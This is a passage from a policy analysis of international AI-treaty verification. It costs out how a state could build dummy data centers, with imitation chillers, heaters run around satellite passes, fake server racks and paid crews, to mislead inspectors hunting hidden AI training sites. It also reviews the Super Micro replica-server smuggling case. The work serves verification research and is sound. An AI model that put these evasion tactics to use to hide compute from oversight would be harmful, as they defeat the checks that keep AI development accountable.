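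The Ajman site is a useful example because its announced capacity is exactly 100 MW. In May 2024, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the data center, the site had only fenced construction yards and storage units. Satellite images from October showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel appeared to be nearing completion only in August, and the roof was well advanced in November, 18 months after the first visible work.

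Most of the equipment that makes a building look like a data center arrives after the roof is finished. Epoch AI assumes by default that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if images show no cooling or power equipment by then. A dummy built at Ajman's pace would therefore take about two years to have all three of Epoch AI's features. Construction can be much faster. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days after being told it would take two years, and a dummy has far less to install and nothing to test. But a hall built much faster than its neighbors might look odd.

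A bare shell could start to look abandoned about five months after its roof was finished, but its owner could plausibly blame the equipment shortage, since a real developer might wait two and a half years for a transformer. Delays are also common. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites a forecast that up to half of the data center projects due this year could be late, and Goldman Sachs finds that historically only about 72 percent of those due within a year opened on time. The excuse would keep the shell plausible, but inspectors could reasonably postpone a visit until the cooling equipment appeared.

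A deceiver that wanted working transformers in place on the day the treaty took effect would have to order them more than two years earlier at current American waiting times, possibly before negotiations had begun. If it used scrap transformers and empty generator containers instead, it could wait until the talks looked likely to succeed and still finish in time, especially if the hall already existed.

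## Cooling equipment and heat

Most large AI sites give off so much heat that some of their cooling equipment has to stand outdoors. Analysts can count the cooling units to estimate how much IT power a building could support. Convincing imitations would produce the same estimate, because the count doesn't show whether the units are running. Inspectors need thermal images or electricity records to find out whether a site is giving off heat.

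### From cooling units to an estimate of power

Cooling towers, which evaporate water, have a few fans several meters across. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many smaller fans, such as the 24 on each chiller at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Analysts measure these features in a satellite image and calculate:

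IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is somewhat greater than one, because power supplies and lighting give off heat too.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, about 30 MW per tower. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is about 212 MW of cooling by the industry's standard conversion. Both figures measure the heat the towers can remove, so the building's IT power would be a little lower. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of the whole site at 237 MW.

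The model is usually less accurate than this. Product specifications suggest that real capacity could be twice or half the estimate, although Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's estimate with another figure, such as one based on the number of chips, the estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. These comparisons probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had used the same data to tune it. Further analysis suggests that 80 percent of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the model would usually put a 100 MW site between 71 and 140 MW. The Federation of American Scientists, using Epoch AI's calculations, gives a range of about 200 to 500 MW for xAI's Colossus, which has a published capacity of 300 MW.

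Mistaking one type of equipment for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI's analysts first took the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard halls, which have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get more power-dense. Until then, a deceiver could use it for the hidden site and put conspicuous fans on the dummies.

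### The price of imitation cooling

To look like a 100 MW site, a dummy would need about four cooling towers the size of those in Omaha, or about 60 imitation chillers if each real one could remove 2 MW of heat. Epoch AI counts the fans on each unit using images with pixels of 30 cm or less, so each imitation would need the right number of fans.

A steel housing with cheap fans might cost $30,000 to $80,000, so a set of 60 would cost roughly $2 million to $5 million. Like the prices for the other imitation equipment, this is an assumption, not a quote. Bernstein estimated the cost of real cooling equipment at $140 million. Adding imitation cooling to the building, substation and generators priced earlier brings the cost of a level 2 dummy to about $32 million to $66 million in the United States, before land.

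The builder could install fewer units because, given the model's error range, inspectors who calculated 71 MW could not rule out 100 MW. But leaving out 29 percent of the units would save only about $1 million on imitations, compared with $40 million on real equipment, so the builder might as well install them all.

The fans should also turn. Analysts can sometimes see in an image that a fan is moving, although, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, they cannot read its speed. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites colored motion artifacts on many of the fans, along with parked cars, as strong evidence that two buildings are operating. The colors probably appear because a satellite records each color at a slightly different moment, and the blades move in between. In Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville*, only a few fans show these artifacts, and Epoch AI lists the site's current IT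 power as zero. A dummy with motionless fans might therefore look unfinished even in an ordinary daylight photograph. If all its fans together drew 1 to 3 MW, running them would cost $0.7 million to $2.2 million a year at average American industrial electricity prices.

### What a thermal image can show

A thermal camera measures infrared radiation, from which analysts estimate a surface's temperature. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* considers infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for a building that stays within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips are constantly running and being cooled. An empty hall would warm in the sun and cool at night.

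Free thermal satellite images are too coarse for most of this work. *HeatMat* (2026), a paper on simulating urban heat, notes that the American Landsat satellite measures surface temperature at 100 meters per pixel every 16 days, with an accuracy of about 3 °C. A large data hall might fill a few of these pixels, and its cooling units would be indistinguishable from the roof.

In temperature data at 500 meters per pixel, an empty shell would look about as warm as a working data center. Researchers led by Andrea Marinoni at the University of Cambridge studied NASA data at this resolution around 8,472 data centers and reported that the land became 2 °C warmer on average once the data centers were operating. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, replied that concrete roofs and parking lots could account for the whole increase. Masley calculated that waste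 heat from a 100 MW site would warm the ground within 1.6 km by only 0.02 to 0.05 °C, while buildings are 20 to 35 °C hotter than grass on a sunny day.

The British company SatVu sells much sharper images. According to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, the company's first satellite took thermal images day and night at 3.5 to 6.8 meters per pixel, could revisit a site every one or two days, and could detect temperature differences of 2 °C or less. Night images should be more useful for spotting dummies, because the sun isn't heating the roofs. At 3.5 meters per pixel, a 5.5-meter tower fan would cover one or two pixels, while the small fans on a chiller would blur together. An analyst could tell a warm row of chillers from a cold one, but could not check each fan.

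HotSat-1 failed after six months, in December 2023. Its successor, HotSat-2, reached orbit in March 2026, and SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reports the first images from a third satellite. In the presentation *HotSat Uncertainty Budget*, McMillan (2026), a SatVu employee, expects two satellites to allow at least two visits a day and a planned fleet of nine to allow 10 to 20. McMillan also estimates that several sources of error in HotSat-1's temperatures typically contribute 2 to 3 °C each, and that one can reach 9 °C, before any allowance for the atmosphere. Errors that shift a whole image matter more when an analyst is estimating how many megawatts the site is giving off than when comparing one cooling unit with the next.

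SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that the company's images can show when a data center starts up, often days or weeks before an announcement, and which chillers and substation units are active. SatVu published it in January, when the company had no working satellite in orbit. It also promises monitoring regardless of weather, although clouds block infrared light. Its close-up example is a bitcoin mine in Texas, whose chillers and transformers give off heat just as a data center's do. An image like that can show that equipment is running, but not whether the heat comes from AI chips, mining machines or electric heaters.

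There appears to be no independent public test of whether HotSat images can distinguish a working data center from an idle one. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful signatures at this resolution but leaves the question to future research. The best public evidence comes from drones, which fly much closer. SynMax, which sells thermal drone flights for $1,000 each, reports that one flight over a campus in Red Oak, Texas, showed a 52 MW unit operating on January 21, 2026, while an industry database still listed it as under construction with a start date of February 28. SynMax also has an interest in such results, but the claim is specific enough for a rival to check. But drones would be of little use for searching a foreign country, because the host controls its airspace.

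Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that thermal imaging would probably also miss an underwater data center, which sheds its heat into the sea, unless the water is shallow and calm. They consider an underwater site less likely than an underground one or one disguised as an industrial facility, because large training runs need constant repairs by hand. During one 54-day run on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours.

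### When images contradicted the owners

The dispute over the gas turbines at Colossus, in Memphis, is a rare public case in which thermal images settled a question that ordinary photographs could not. By April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at the site, but local officials said that only 15 were operating. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), which opposed the project, thermal imaging showed that nearly all 35 were running. Willison cites a Guardian report that puts the number at 33. Journalists have since used the same method at xAI's turbine site in Southaven, Mississippi, for Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*.

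The Federation of American Scientists calls the turbines a clear violation of xAI's permits, but a defender of the project, quoted by Willison, said temporary turbines need no permit for up to 364 days. xAI received approval for 15 permanent turbines in July 2025, and the Federation's analyst counted 12 in an image from that October.

The Memphis case is encouraging, but it was easier than identifying a dummy would be. Turbine exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air, whereas a chiller may be only slightly warmer than its surroundings. The turbines' owner was also not trying to fool a thermal camera.

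Khazna was wrong about both the steelwork and the opening date of its 100 MW Ajman data center. In October 2024 it announced that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in August 2025 the steel frame was only nearing completion. By then Khazna had moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* also mentions a delay. Anyone who relied on the original announcement would have overestimated the site's working capacity by 100 MW.

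Inspectors would have good reason to check an owner's statements against images. But a false statement is weak evidence that a site is a dummy, because real developers also make false statements for ordinary commercial reasons.

### The electricity bill

A dummy that gives off as much heat as a real site has to use as much electricity. Epoch AI's cost model assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average for American industry weighted toward states with many data centers. It also assumes that servers use 71 percent of their maximum power on average, and that cooling and other overheads multiply this by 1.14. For 100 MW of IT power:

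- 100 MW × 0.71 × 1.14 = 80.9 MW on average
- 80.9 MW × 8,760 hours = about 709,000 megawatt-hours a year
- 709,000 megawatt-hours × $83.40 = about $59 million a year

One year's electricity would cost about as much as an entire level 2 dummy. Twenty such dummies would draw 1.6 GW from the grid and use $1.2 billion of electricity a year, slightly more than the extra $1.14 billion it would cost to split up the hidden site instead. Unlike a building or a transformer, the electricity can't be resold, so its cost is lost unless the load earns it back, as a cryptocurrency mine might.

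The equipment for making the heat is cheap by comparison. In a real data center, pipes carry heat from the servers to the cooling units. A dummy could leave the hall cold and have electric heaters directly under the fans of its imitation chillers, where a thermal camera would look. If heaters cost $50,000 to $100,000 per MW, a 100 MW set would cost $5 million to $10 million. With a working substation in place of the imitation one, a level 3 dummy would cost roughly $55 million to $103 million to build. That estimate excludes any smaller transformers the heaters might need, but it is still far below the $1.2 billion for a powered shell.

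### Cheaper ways to look warm

A deceiver would have to pay the full electricity bill only if inspectors could measure the site's power use. A thermal camera measures temperature, and a chiller can be just as warm while giving off much less heat. The heat leaving a unit depends on both the airflow and how much the air warms, so if the fans turn at a tenth of their normal speed, the heaters need only about a tenth of the power to warm the air by the same amount. Since analysts cannot measure fan speed in an image, a dummy running at 10 to 20 percent of the normal load might look fully active, at a cost of $6 million to $12 million a year. The method risks detection because very slow fans might not leave visible motion artifacts, and the substation would be cooler than one carrying a full load.

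The deceiver could also run the heaters only when a satellite was due. HotSat-1 passed over a given place at about the same local times each day, shortly after midnight and shortly after noon. Running the heaters for two hours around each pass would cut the bill to a sixth, or about $10 million at full load and $1 million to $2 million with slow fans. This schedule would stop working if SatVu's planned fleet made 10 to 20 passes a day, because the gaps between passes would average one to two and a half hours. Even now, a single image taken at an unexpected time by an aircraft or an intelligence satellite could reveal that a supposedly busy data center was cold. A state that had already spent $50 million on a dummy would be unwise to take that risk to save $5 million or $10 million a year.

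It is harder to fool inspectors who have electricity records, which would show that a site draws only 15 MW however warm its chillers look. The owner could plausibly explain the low consumption for a while, because operators usually fill a new data center with servers over months or years. A dummy that drew 20 percent of the normal load, for $12 million a year, could pass for a 100 MW site that had recently opened. But inspectors looking for a large training run would probably visit the sites with higher consumption first.

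| Evidence available to inspectors | What a 100 MW dummy has to do | Approximate electricity cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp daylight images | Keep its fans turning | $0.7–2.2 million |
| Two thermal images a day, at known times | Run heaters at 10–20% load for four hours a day | $1–2 million |
| Frequent or unpredictable thermal images | Run heaters at 10–20% load all day | $6–12 million |
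| Thermal images and reliable electricity records | Draw the full normal load | $59 million |

The costs in the first three rows depend on assumptions about fans and heaters that nobody seems to have tested. The last row assumes that the records are reliable. A state that runs its own grid could falsify them as easily as permits, and would then have to pay the full cost only if inspectors had their own meters on the power line or some other source that the state could not alter.

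Heat from gas is cheaper than heat from electricity. At an assumed price of $4 per million British thermal units, burning enough gas to match the full 81 MW would cost about $10 million a year. The deceiver could explain the missing grid load by claiming to generate power on site, which is no longer unusual. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, report that American developers had 189 GW of gas-fired capacity for data centers in development by the middle of this year. However, the dummy would need convincing copies of turbines and a real gas supply.

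Burning gas also produces nitrogen dioxide, which some satellites can measure. Qiang and colleagues studied the turbines that power xAI's Colossus 2, which reached about 1.5 GW in May 2026, and found that the increase in nitrogen dioxide there was the most unusual among 656 urban locations in the United States. For every 100 MW of turbines without catalytic pollution controls, nitrogen dioxide near the site rose by 0.16 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimeter. Before the turbines arrived, the local excess measured by a second satellite had varied from year to year between 0.05 and 0.21 × 10¹⁵, so the emissions from a single 100 MW dummy would be hard to pick out.

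Pipeline records would probably be a better check. Qiang and colleagues found that contracted pipeline capacity for the Colossus 2 site increased on May 7, 2026, the same month the turbine fleet reached 1.5 GW.

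## Chip deliveries, fiber and staff

Filling a 100 MW dummy with real servers and networking would cost the deceiver $2.6 billion. From a distance, though, the only signs of chips are trucks, boxes and people, which are all cheap to imitate. But chips also leave records elsewhere, which makes the deception harder. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and most countries have to import them, whereas a local firm can build a steel box that looks like a chiller.

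### Racks and truckloads

Servers stand in racks, which are metal cabinets a little taller than a person. At Bernstein's estimates of $3.5 billion for 100 MW and $5.9 million per rack, a 100 MW site would have about 590 racks. Epoch AI assumes in its cost model that a site uses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 chips. If each rack draws about 130 kilowatts and the AI servers use 88 of the 100 MW, the site would hold about 675 racks. Older equipment takes up more space. A site with 100,000 H100 chips, eight to a server and four servers to a rack, would need 12,500 servers and about 3,100 racks.

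If a truck carries 8 to 12 complete racks, the newer equipment would arrive in 50 to 85 truckloads, each worth $30 million to $50 million. The older servers would take perhaps 125 to 250 truckloads at 50 to 100 boxes each. Over three months, this is roughly one truck every other day to three a day. Concrete and steel deliveries bring far more traffic to a building site, so a satellite that passes every few days would be unlikely to show anything unusual. The deliveries are useful evidence only if someone recognizes the cargo, such as a driver, a customs officer or an informant.

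A deceiver could send 250 trucks of empty boxes for no more than about $0.5 million, assuming $2,000 a trip. Filling the hall with 600 to 700 imitation racks would cost $2 million to $7 million, assuming $3,000 to $10,000 for each cabinet and its empty server cases. That is less than 0.3 percent of the price of the real equipment.

### The Super Micro case

The best evidence that people can make imitation servers in large numbers comes from an American smuggling case. The United States requires a license to export advanced AI chips to China, and its officials sometimes visit foreign buyers to check that the chips are still there. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to evade the export rules. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw (a co-founder and board member), Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang (a manager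 in Taiwan) and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun (a contractor).

According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. It then allegedly sent many of them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. To deceive Super Micro's compliance team, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers were supposed to be. They allegedly placed some in a rented warehouse for a company audit in August 2025 and reused some of the same replicas for a US Department of Commerce inspection, which AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates to December 2025.

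Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, estimates that $2.5 billion would have bought about 80,000 chips, which makes the purchases close in size to the 100 MW example. At eight chips per server, Company-1 would have bought about 10,000 servers for $250,000 each. At that price, the $510 million would have paid for about 2,000. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers" when announcing the charges, but the dollar amounts are more consistent with the thousands of replicas that prosecutors describe.

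Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial, and Chang is a fugitive. The plea establishes that Sun took part in the conspiracies, but the dollar amounts and the number of replicas remain allegations against the other defendants.

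The case grew on December 8, 2026, when the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman. Prosecutors allege that Shao financed purchases for the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and its customers, and coordinated the shipments to China. According to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed* (2026), Shao is also a fugitive. Prosecutors have charged neither Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful, nor Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals".

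How well the replicas worked is less clear. The Department of Justice describes the second display as an attempt to pass the Commerce inspection, without saying whether it succeeded. The replicas were allegedly reused four months after the audit, which suggests that the auditors had not exposed them. But the auditors may not have looked hard. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the first indictment, Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with Company-1's executives to control access during audits. The case is therefore better evidence that replicas are affordable than that they can fool a careful visitor.

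The purchases already looked suspicious for other reasons. As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team paused shipments and began audits. Prosecutors say that Company-1 had far too little data center space for the servers, and that Chang helped produce false leases to suggest otherwise. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker preparing the replicas for the Commerce inspection. The Attorney General said in December 2026 that the investigation behind the latest charges had been running for more than a year, so it began around the time of that inspection or earlier.

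The alleged scheme began around October 2023, 29 months before the first charges. A deceiver that needed to keep a site hidden for only a year or two might have finished by then.

### Why a treaty dummy is a different deception

Super Micro's auditors knew from sales records that the servers existed and wanted to see them. The replicas were meant to account for chips that had gone elsewhere. A dummy data center under a treaty has to look as if it holds chips that were never delivered, so inspectors with good sales records could find the discrepancy without visiting the site.

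A smuggler and the host of a dummy data center also want different things from an inspection. The smuggler wants inspectors to believe the replicas are real and leave satisfied. If treaty inspectors believed that a dummy's racks contained undeclared AI chips, they would accuse the host of breaking the agreement, and the host would have to prove that its own servers were fake. The host would therefore want imitation racks that fool potential informants, such as truck drivers, but that inspectors can recognize as fake. If it did not expect informants, it would have little reason to install any imitation racks.

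Cheating at a declared site is the closer parallel to the Super Micro case. A state could move chips from a declared data center to a hidden one and leave replicas behind, which would fool an inspector who only counted cabinets. The replicas would have to survive a close look, because this kind of cheating works only if inspectors leave believing the chips are still there.

Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* mentions claims that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centers in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then shipped the chips onward. If the claims are true, the sites were closer to a dummy data center than a warehouse of replicas is, though they contained real chips during the audits. The article gives no evidence for the claims.

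### What sales and customs records can show

Records can lead to a visit, as they did in the American investigation of Megaspeed. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed the chief executive. Unlike inspectors at a dummy data center, the agents arrived with a reason to ask about particular chips.

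Comparing import records with an inventory of a company's sites can show that chips are unaccounted for. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other roughly 50,000 might have been in warehouses or might have left the country. Nvidia later said that it had checked more warehouses and found hardware that had been missing, but it did not say how many chips.

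For a dummy, inspectors would look for the opposite gap, a site with the power and cooling for 100,000 chips and no record that anyone delivered them. They would have to trust the records a great deal before they crossed the building off their list. There are several reasons for doubt:

- **Manufacturers can miscount.** Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays Bloomberg's report that Nvidia's count of chips sold to Megaspeed through partners, which it gave to American officials, was 50,000 too low.
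- **Sales can continue after a ban.** Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. But according to the Malaysian trade data that Stanciuc cites, at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips reached the company that November. At 72 chips per rack, they would fill more than a third of the racks at a 100 MW site.
- **Customs categories are too broad.** Tom's Hardware points out that the standard product codes do not distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops.
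- **Employees can help smugglers.** Taiwanese prosecutors have charged nine people with illegally exporting AI servers to China, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

National import totals are useful mainly in countries that import few chips. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* reports that Malaysia imported about $6.45 billion of GPUs, the type of chip most often used for AI, in the first four months of 2025. The servers for a 100 MW site would cost about 40 percent of that, so they could have been among those imports without standing out. A claim that a 100 MW site was full would be much less believable in a country that had recorded almost no imports. Records of individual shipments would be more useful than totals. In 2025, the United States asked Malaysia to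 monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to a Financial Times interview with the Malaysian trade minister cited by Fortune (2025).

Smuggling would help China pass off a dummy data center as real, because inspectors could not conclude that the building was empty just because sales records showed no chips going to it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the central estimate, the chips would fill six or seven 100 MW sites. Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists have probably detected only about a quarter of diverted chips, but allows for 10 to 80 percent.

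Public records show only a small part of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips in trade data. The shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, and were worth about $13.4 million in total, or half a percent of Company-1's purchases. In Chinese government records covering about six months, C4ADS found universities and research institutes buying just 56 restricted chips. It says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

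Records from inside a country sometimes reveal chip sales that other sources miss. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*, invoices held by China's tax administration showed that the company Sharetronic had sold about 300 restricted servers to a subsidiary for $92 million. A foreign analyst who found similar invoices for a suspicious building would take it more seriously as a possible AI data center. But a state could forge tax invoices as easily as permits, so an invoice from a domestic seller should count for less than one that a foreign manufacturer can confirm.

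The cross-check works best against a state that imports all its AI chips from countries that share their records with the inspectors. China is the hardest case because it has smuggled chips and also makes its own. Huawei's chips do not cross a border on their way to a Chinese data center, so there are no customs records to compare. The agreement would have to give inspectors access to the factories' production records instead.

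The same uncertainty makes records more useful for ranking buildings than for clearing them. If a state had 21 suspicious sites and the known stock of missing chips could fill only two, inspectors would know that most of the sites were empty or had some other use, but not which ones. To find out, they would need to trace chips to particular addresses.

### The fiber connection

A data center needs fiber-optic cables to exchange data with the outside world. At an assumed $50,000 to $100,000 per kilometer of buried cable, two separate routes of 20 km each would cost $2 million to $4 million, not counting the equipment at each end. Even at twice that cost, fiber would be a negligible part of a $3.8 billion site.

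Satellite images show little of a fiber connection once a crew has filled in the trench. A dummy data center would need a kilometer of trench and a few access covers at the road, which might cost $50,000 to $100,000. Most of that money pays for digging, so the builder might as well lay a real cable, which would put a genuine connection in telecom companies' records.

Outsiders can learn different things about the traffic depending on where they are:

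- A person outside the fence can't see any traffic, since the light stays inside the cable.
- A network operator can measure how much data passes and when. Encryption hides the content but not the volume.
- An intelligence agency with access to a cable can make the same measurements, and may learn which other sites the data comes from.
- If the owner leases unused fiber and operates it with its own equipment, the telecom company may know only that the cable exists.

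Heavy traffic would not prove that a site was doing AI work, because video services and ordinary cloud providers also move a lot of data. The deceiver could also send random encrypted data between a dummy and another building for little more than the price of the link.

Light traffic would not prove that a site was empty either. Training an AI model requires enormous amounts of communication among the chips, but that communication stays inside the building when they are all in one place. The training data can be small. A text dataset of 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, takes up about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token. A 100-gigabit-per-second link could deliver it in 80 minutes. The finished model would be even smaller.

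People could carry training data into a hidden site and trained models out of it on hard drives, without using a network. Fortune (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of training data, planning to use Nvidia chips there and bring the resulting models home. Steady internet traffic is therefore probably the wrong sign for inspectors to look for, since a single secret training run doesn't need the constant exchange of data that serving millions of users does.

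Fiber would be more informative if a state split one training run among several sites, a scenario Scher and Thiergart considered. The sites would have to exchange updates repeatedly, so their links might carry bursts of traffic at regular intervals. A dummy could copy this pattern, but only if the deceiver expected inspectors to have measurements from inside the network.

### Builders and operators

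A real data center takes many people to build but few to run. If a third of the $1.2 billion non-server cost pays for labor at $130,000 per worker per year, building a 100 MW site takes about 3,100 worker-years, or an average of more than 1,500 people over two years, with more at the peak. These are rough estimates for the United States, and the construction cost already includes these wages.

A level 2 dummy needs a much smaller workforce. Under the same assumptions, its price of $32 million to $66 million gives only 80 to 170 worker-years. The difference would be most obvious after the roof was finished, when electricians and pipefitters would be busy inside a real site for months but most of the work at a dummy would be over. An analyst might then see full parking lots at the real site and empty ones at the dummy.

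Hiring 1,000 more people for a year to make the site look busy would cost $130 million, twice the upper estimate for the whole level 2 dummy. A state could spend less by using soldiers, whom it has to pay anyway, or by parking old cars at the site. It could also spread the real work over a longer period. None of these would look exactly like a normal project, but inspectors would need frequent images to notice, and construction delays are common enough to explain many months with little activity.

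The operating crew is easier to copy. A 100 MW site might employ 50 to 100 people, including guards, at a cost of $5 million to $15 million a year. Epoch AI also calculates labor costs by multiplying the number of employees by their wages. A dummy needs only the people outsiders would expect to see. Keeping one guard post occupied day and night takes about five people, so three posts would need 15. With another 15 to 25 people arriving for day shifts, the crew would cost $2 million to $4 million a year at American wages.

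| Signal at 100 MW, US prices | Real site | Cheapest plausible imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $2.6 billion | $2–7 million |
| Truck deliveries | part of the equipment's price | up to $0.5 million |
| Fiber, without equipment at the ends | $2–4 million | up to $0.1 million |
| Operating staff, per year | $5–15 million | $2–4 million |

A level 4 dummy, which adds the first three imitations to a level 3 dummy, would cost roughly $57 million to $111 million to build. Most of that still pays for the building, the heaters and the substation. The staff would cost less than the electricity at the full normal load, but about as much as the electricity under the cheaper heating schedules. For 20 dummies, the deceiver would need 600 to 800 people and pay them a total of $40 million to $80 million a year.

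### The traces people leave

Parked cars are the easiest trace to see from above, and Epoch AI counted them among the signs that two of Meta's buildings were in use. Thirty secondhand cars at $5,000 each would cost $150,000. They would have to be moved, because a lot where no car moves for a month looks abandoned. A crew that drives to work solves this problem.

Job advertisements are almost free to post and can mention cooling, high-voltage equipment or night shifts. Posting too many would be a mistake, since a real hidden site would probably recruit quietly or transfer people from a state company. Employees' online profiles could be more convincing but are harder to control, because a technician who claims to have spent a year at a site may have former colleagues who know the claim is false.

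Phone location data can reveal when people arrive and leave. Some mobile apps record it and companies sell it, and network operators hold similar data. A dummy would need real shift workers, not just parked cars, to produce a believable pattern. But the guards at a secret site may well make everyone leave their phones at the gate or at home, so an absence of phones does not distinguish an empty building from a hidden data center. Phone data would be more useful if inspectors could follow the people who built the site to their next job.

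A letter from the Office of Senator Cotton describes a report that Megaspeed's offices in Malaysia and Singapore were nearly empty, and that the few employees there said they rarely saw the company's executives. According to the same report, American officials found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. Inspectors could therefore find real chips that are not running.

### The risk that somebody talks

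Anyone who works at a dummy could reveal it to the inspectors. If each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of revealing the deception in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a thousand, a crew of 40 has a 4 percent chance of leaking in a year. For 20 dummies with 800 employees in total, the chance is 55 percent. If the 20 dummies also took 3,000 builders who understood what they were building, the chance that at least one builder would leak in a year would be 95 percent.

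Nobody knows the right value of *p*, and it would vary among workers. Someone who installs hollow cooling units has reason to be suspicious, unlike someone who pours concrete for a bare shell. Workers at a dummy may also feel less need to speak out than workers at a real hidden site, because guarding an empty hall does not endanger anyone. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because if one contractor builds all 20 dummies, a single manager could reveal the whole list.

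Baker and colleagues consider three ways to get information from people: programs that protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. All three need relatively little new technology, an advantage over monitoring devices that do not exist yet. But Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of these methods as unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A dummy data center does not need many accomplices, and a state could keep most of them quiet by threatening their families.

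The Super Micro investigators had advantages that treaty inspectors might lack. They obtained surveillance footage from a warehouse, and American prosecutors could offer a defendant a deal. At a dummy data center, the host state would own the cameras and run the courts. It could punish people for talking to the inspectors, unless the agreement protected witnesses and gave them a safe way to leave.

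A leak about one dummy would hurt the state more than losing that building, because inspectors would learn that it was building dummies and would reasonably ask what it was trying to protect. They could then look for other sites that used the same contractor, trucking company or model of imitation chiller. The state could limit this risk by using different suppliers for each site, but it would give up the savings from buying 20 sets of everything at once.

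## Buildings that look suspicious at little or no extra cost

A state can avoid most of the cost of a dummy by using a building that already has another purpose, or one that it can sell afterward. Cryptocurrency mines, unoccupied data centers and ordinary cloud data centers all have some of the same signals as an AI data center, and honest states have plenty of them too. The state turns such a building into a dummy by leaving it undeclared, or by adding a signal or two, to make inspectors use a visit on it.

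### Working out the net cost

The formula for net cost is:

Net cost = construction cost + interest + running costs − income − resale value

Suppose a deceiver holds a $1.2 billion powered shell empty for two years. CBRE's *State of the Market*, a report by a real estate company, gives a recent price for borrowing. Meridian Arc sold $5.7 billion of bonds at a yield of 6.25 percent to pay for a 430 MW campus in Indiana. At that rate, two years of interest on the shell would cost $150 million. If guards, insurance and maintenance cost 1 percent of the construction price each year, which is an assumption, they add $24 million. The building earns nothing, so the net cost depends on what a buyer will pay for it:

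| Resale price after two years | Net cost of the powered shell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.37 billion |
| $0.6 billion | $774 million |
| $1.2 billion | $174 million |
| $1.37 billion | zero |

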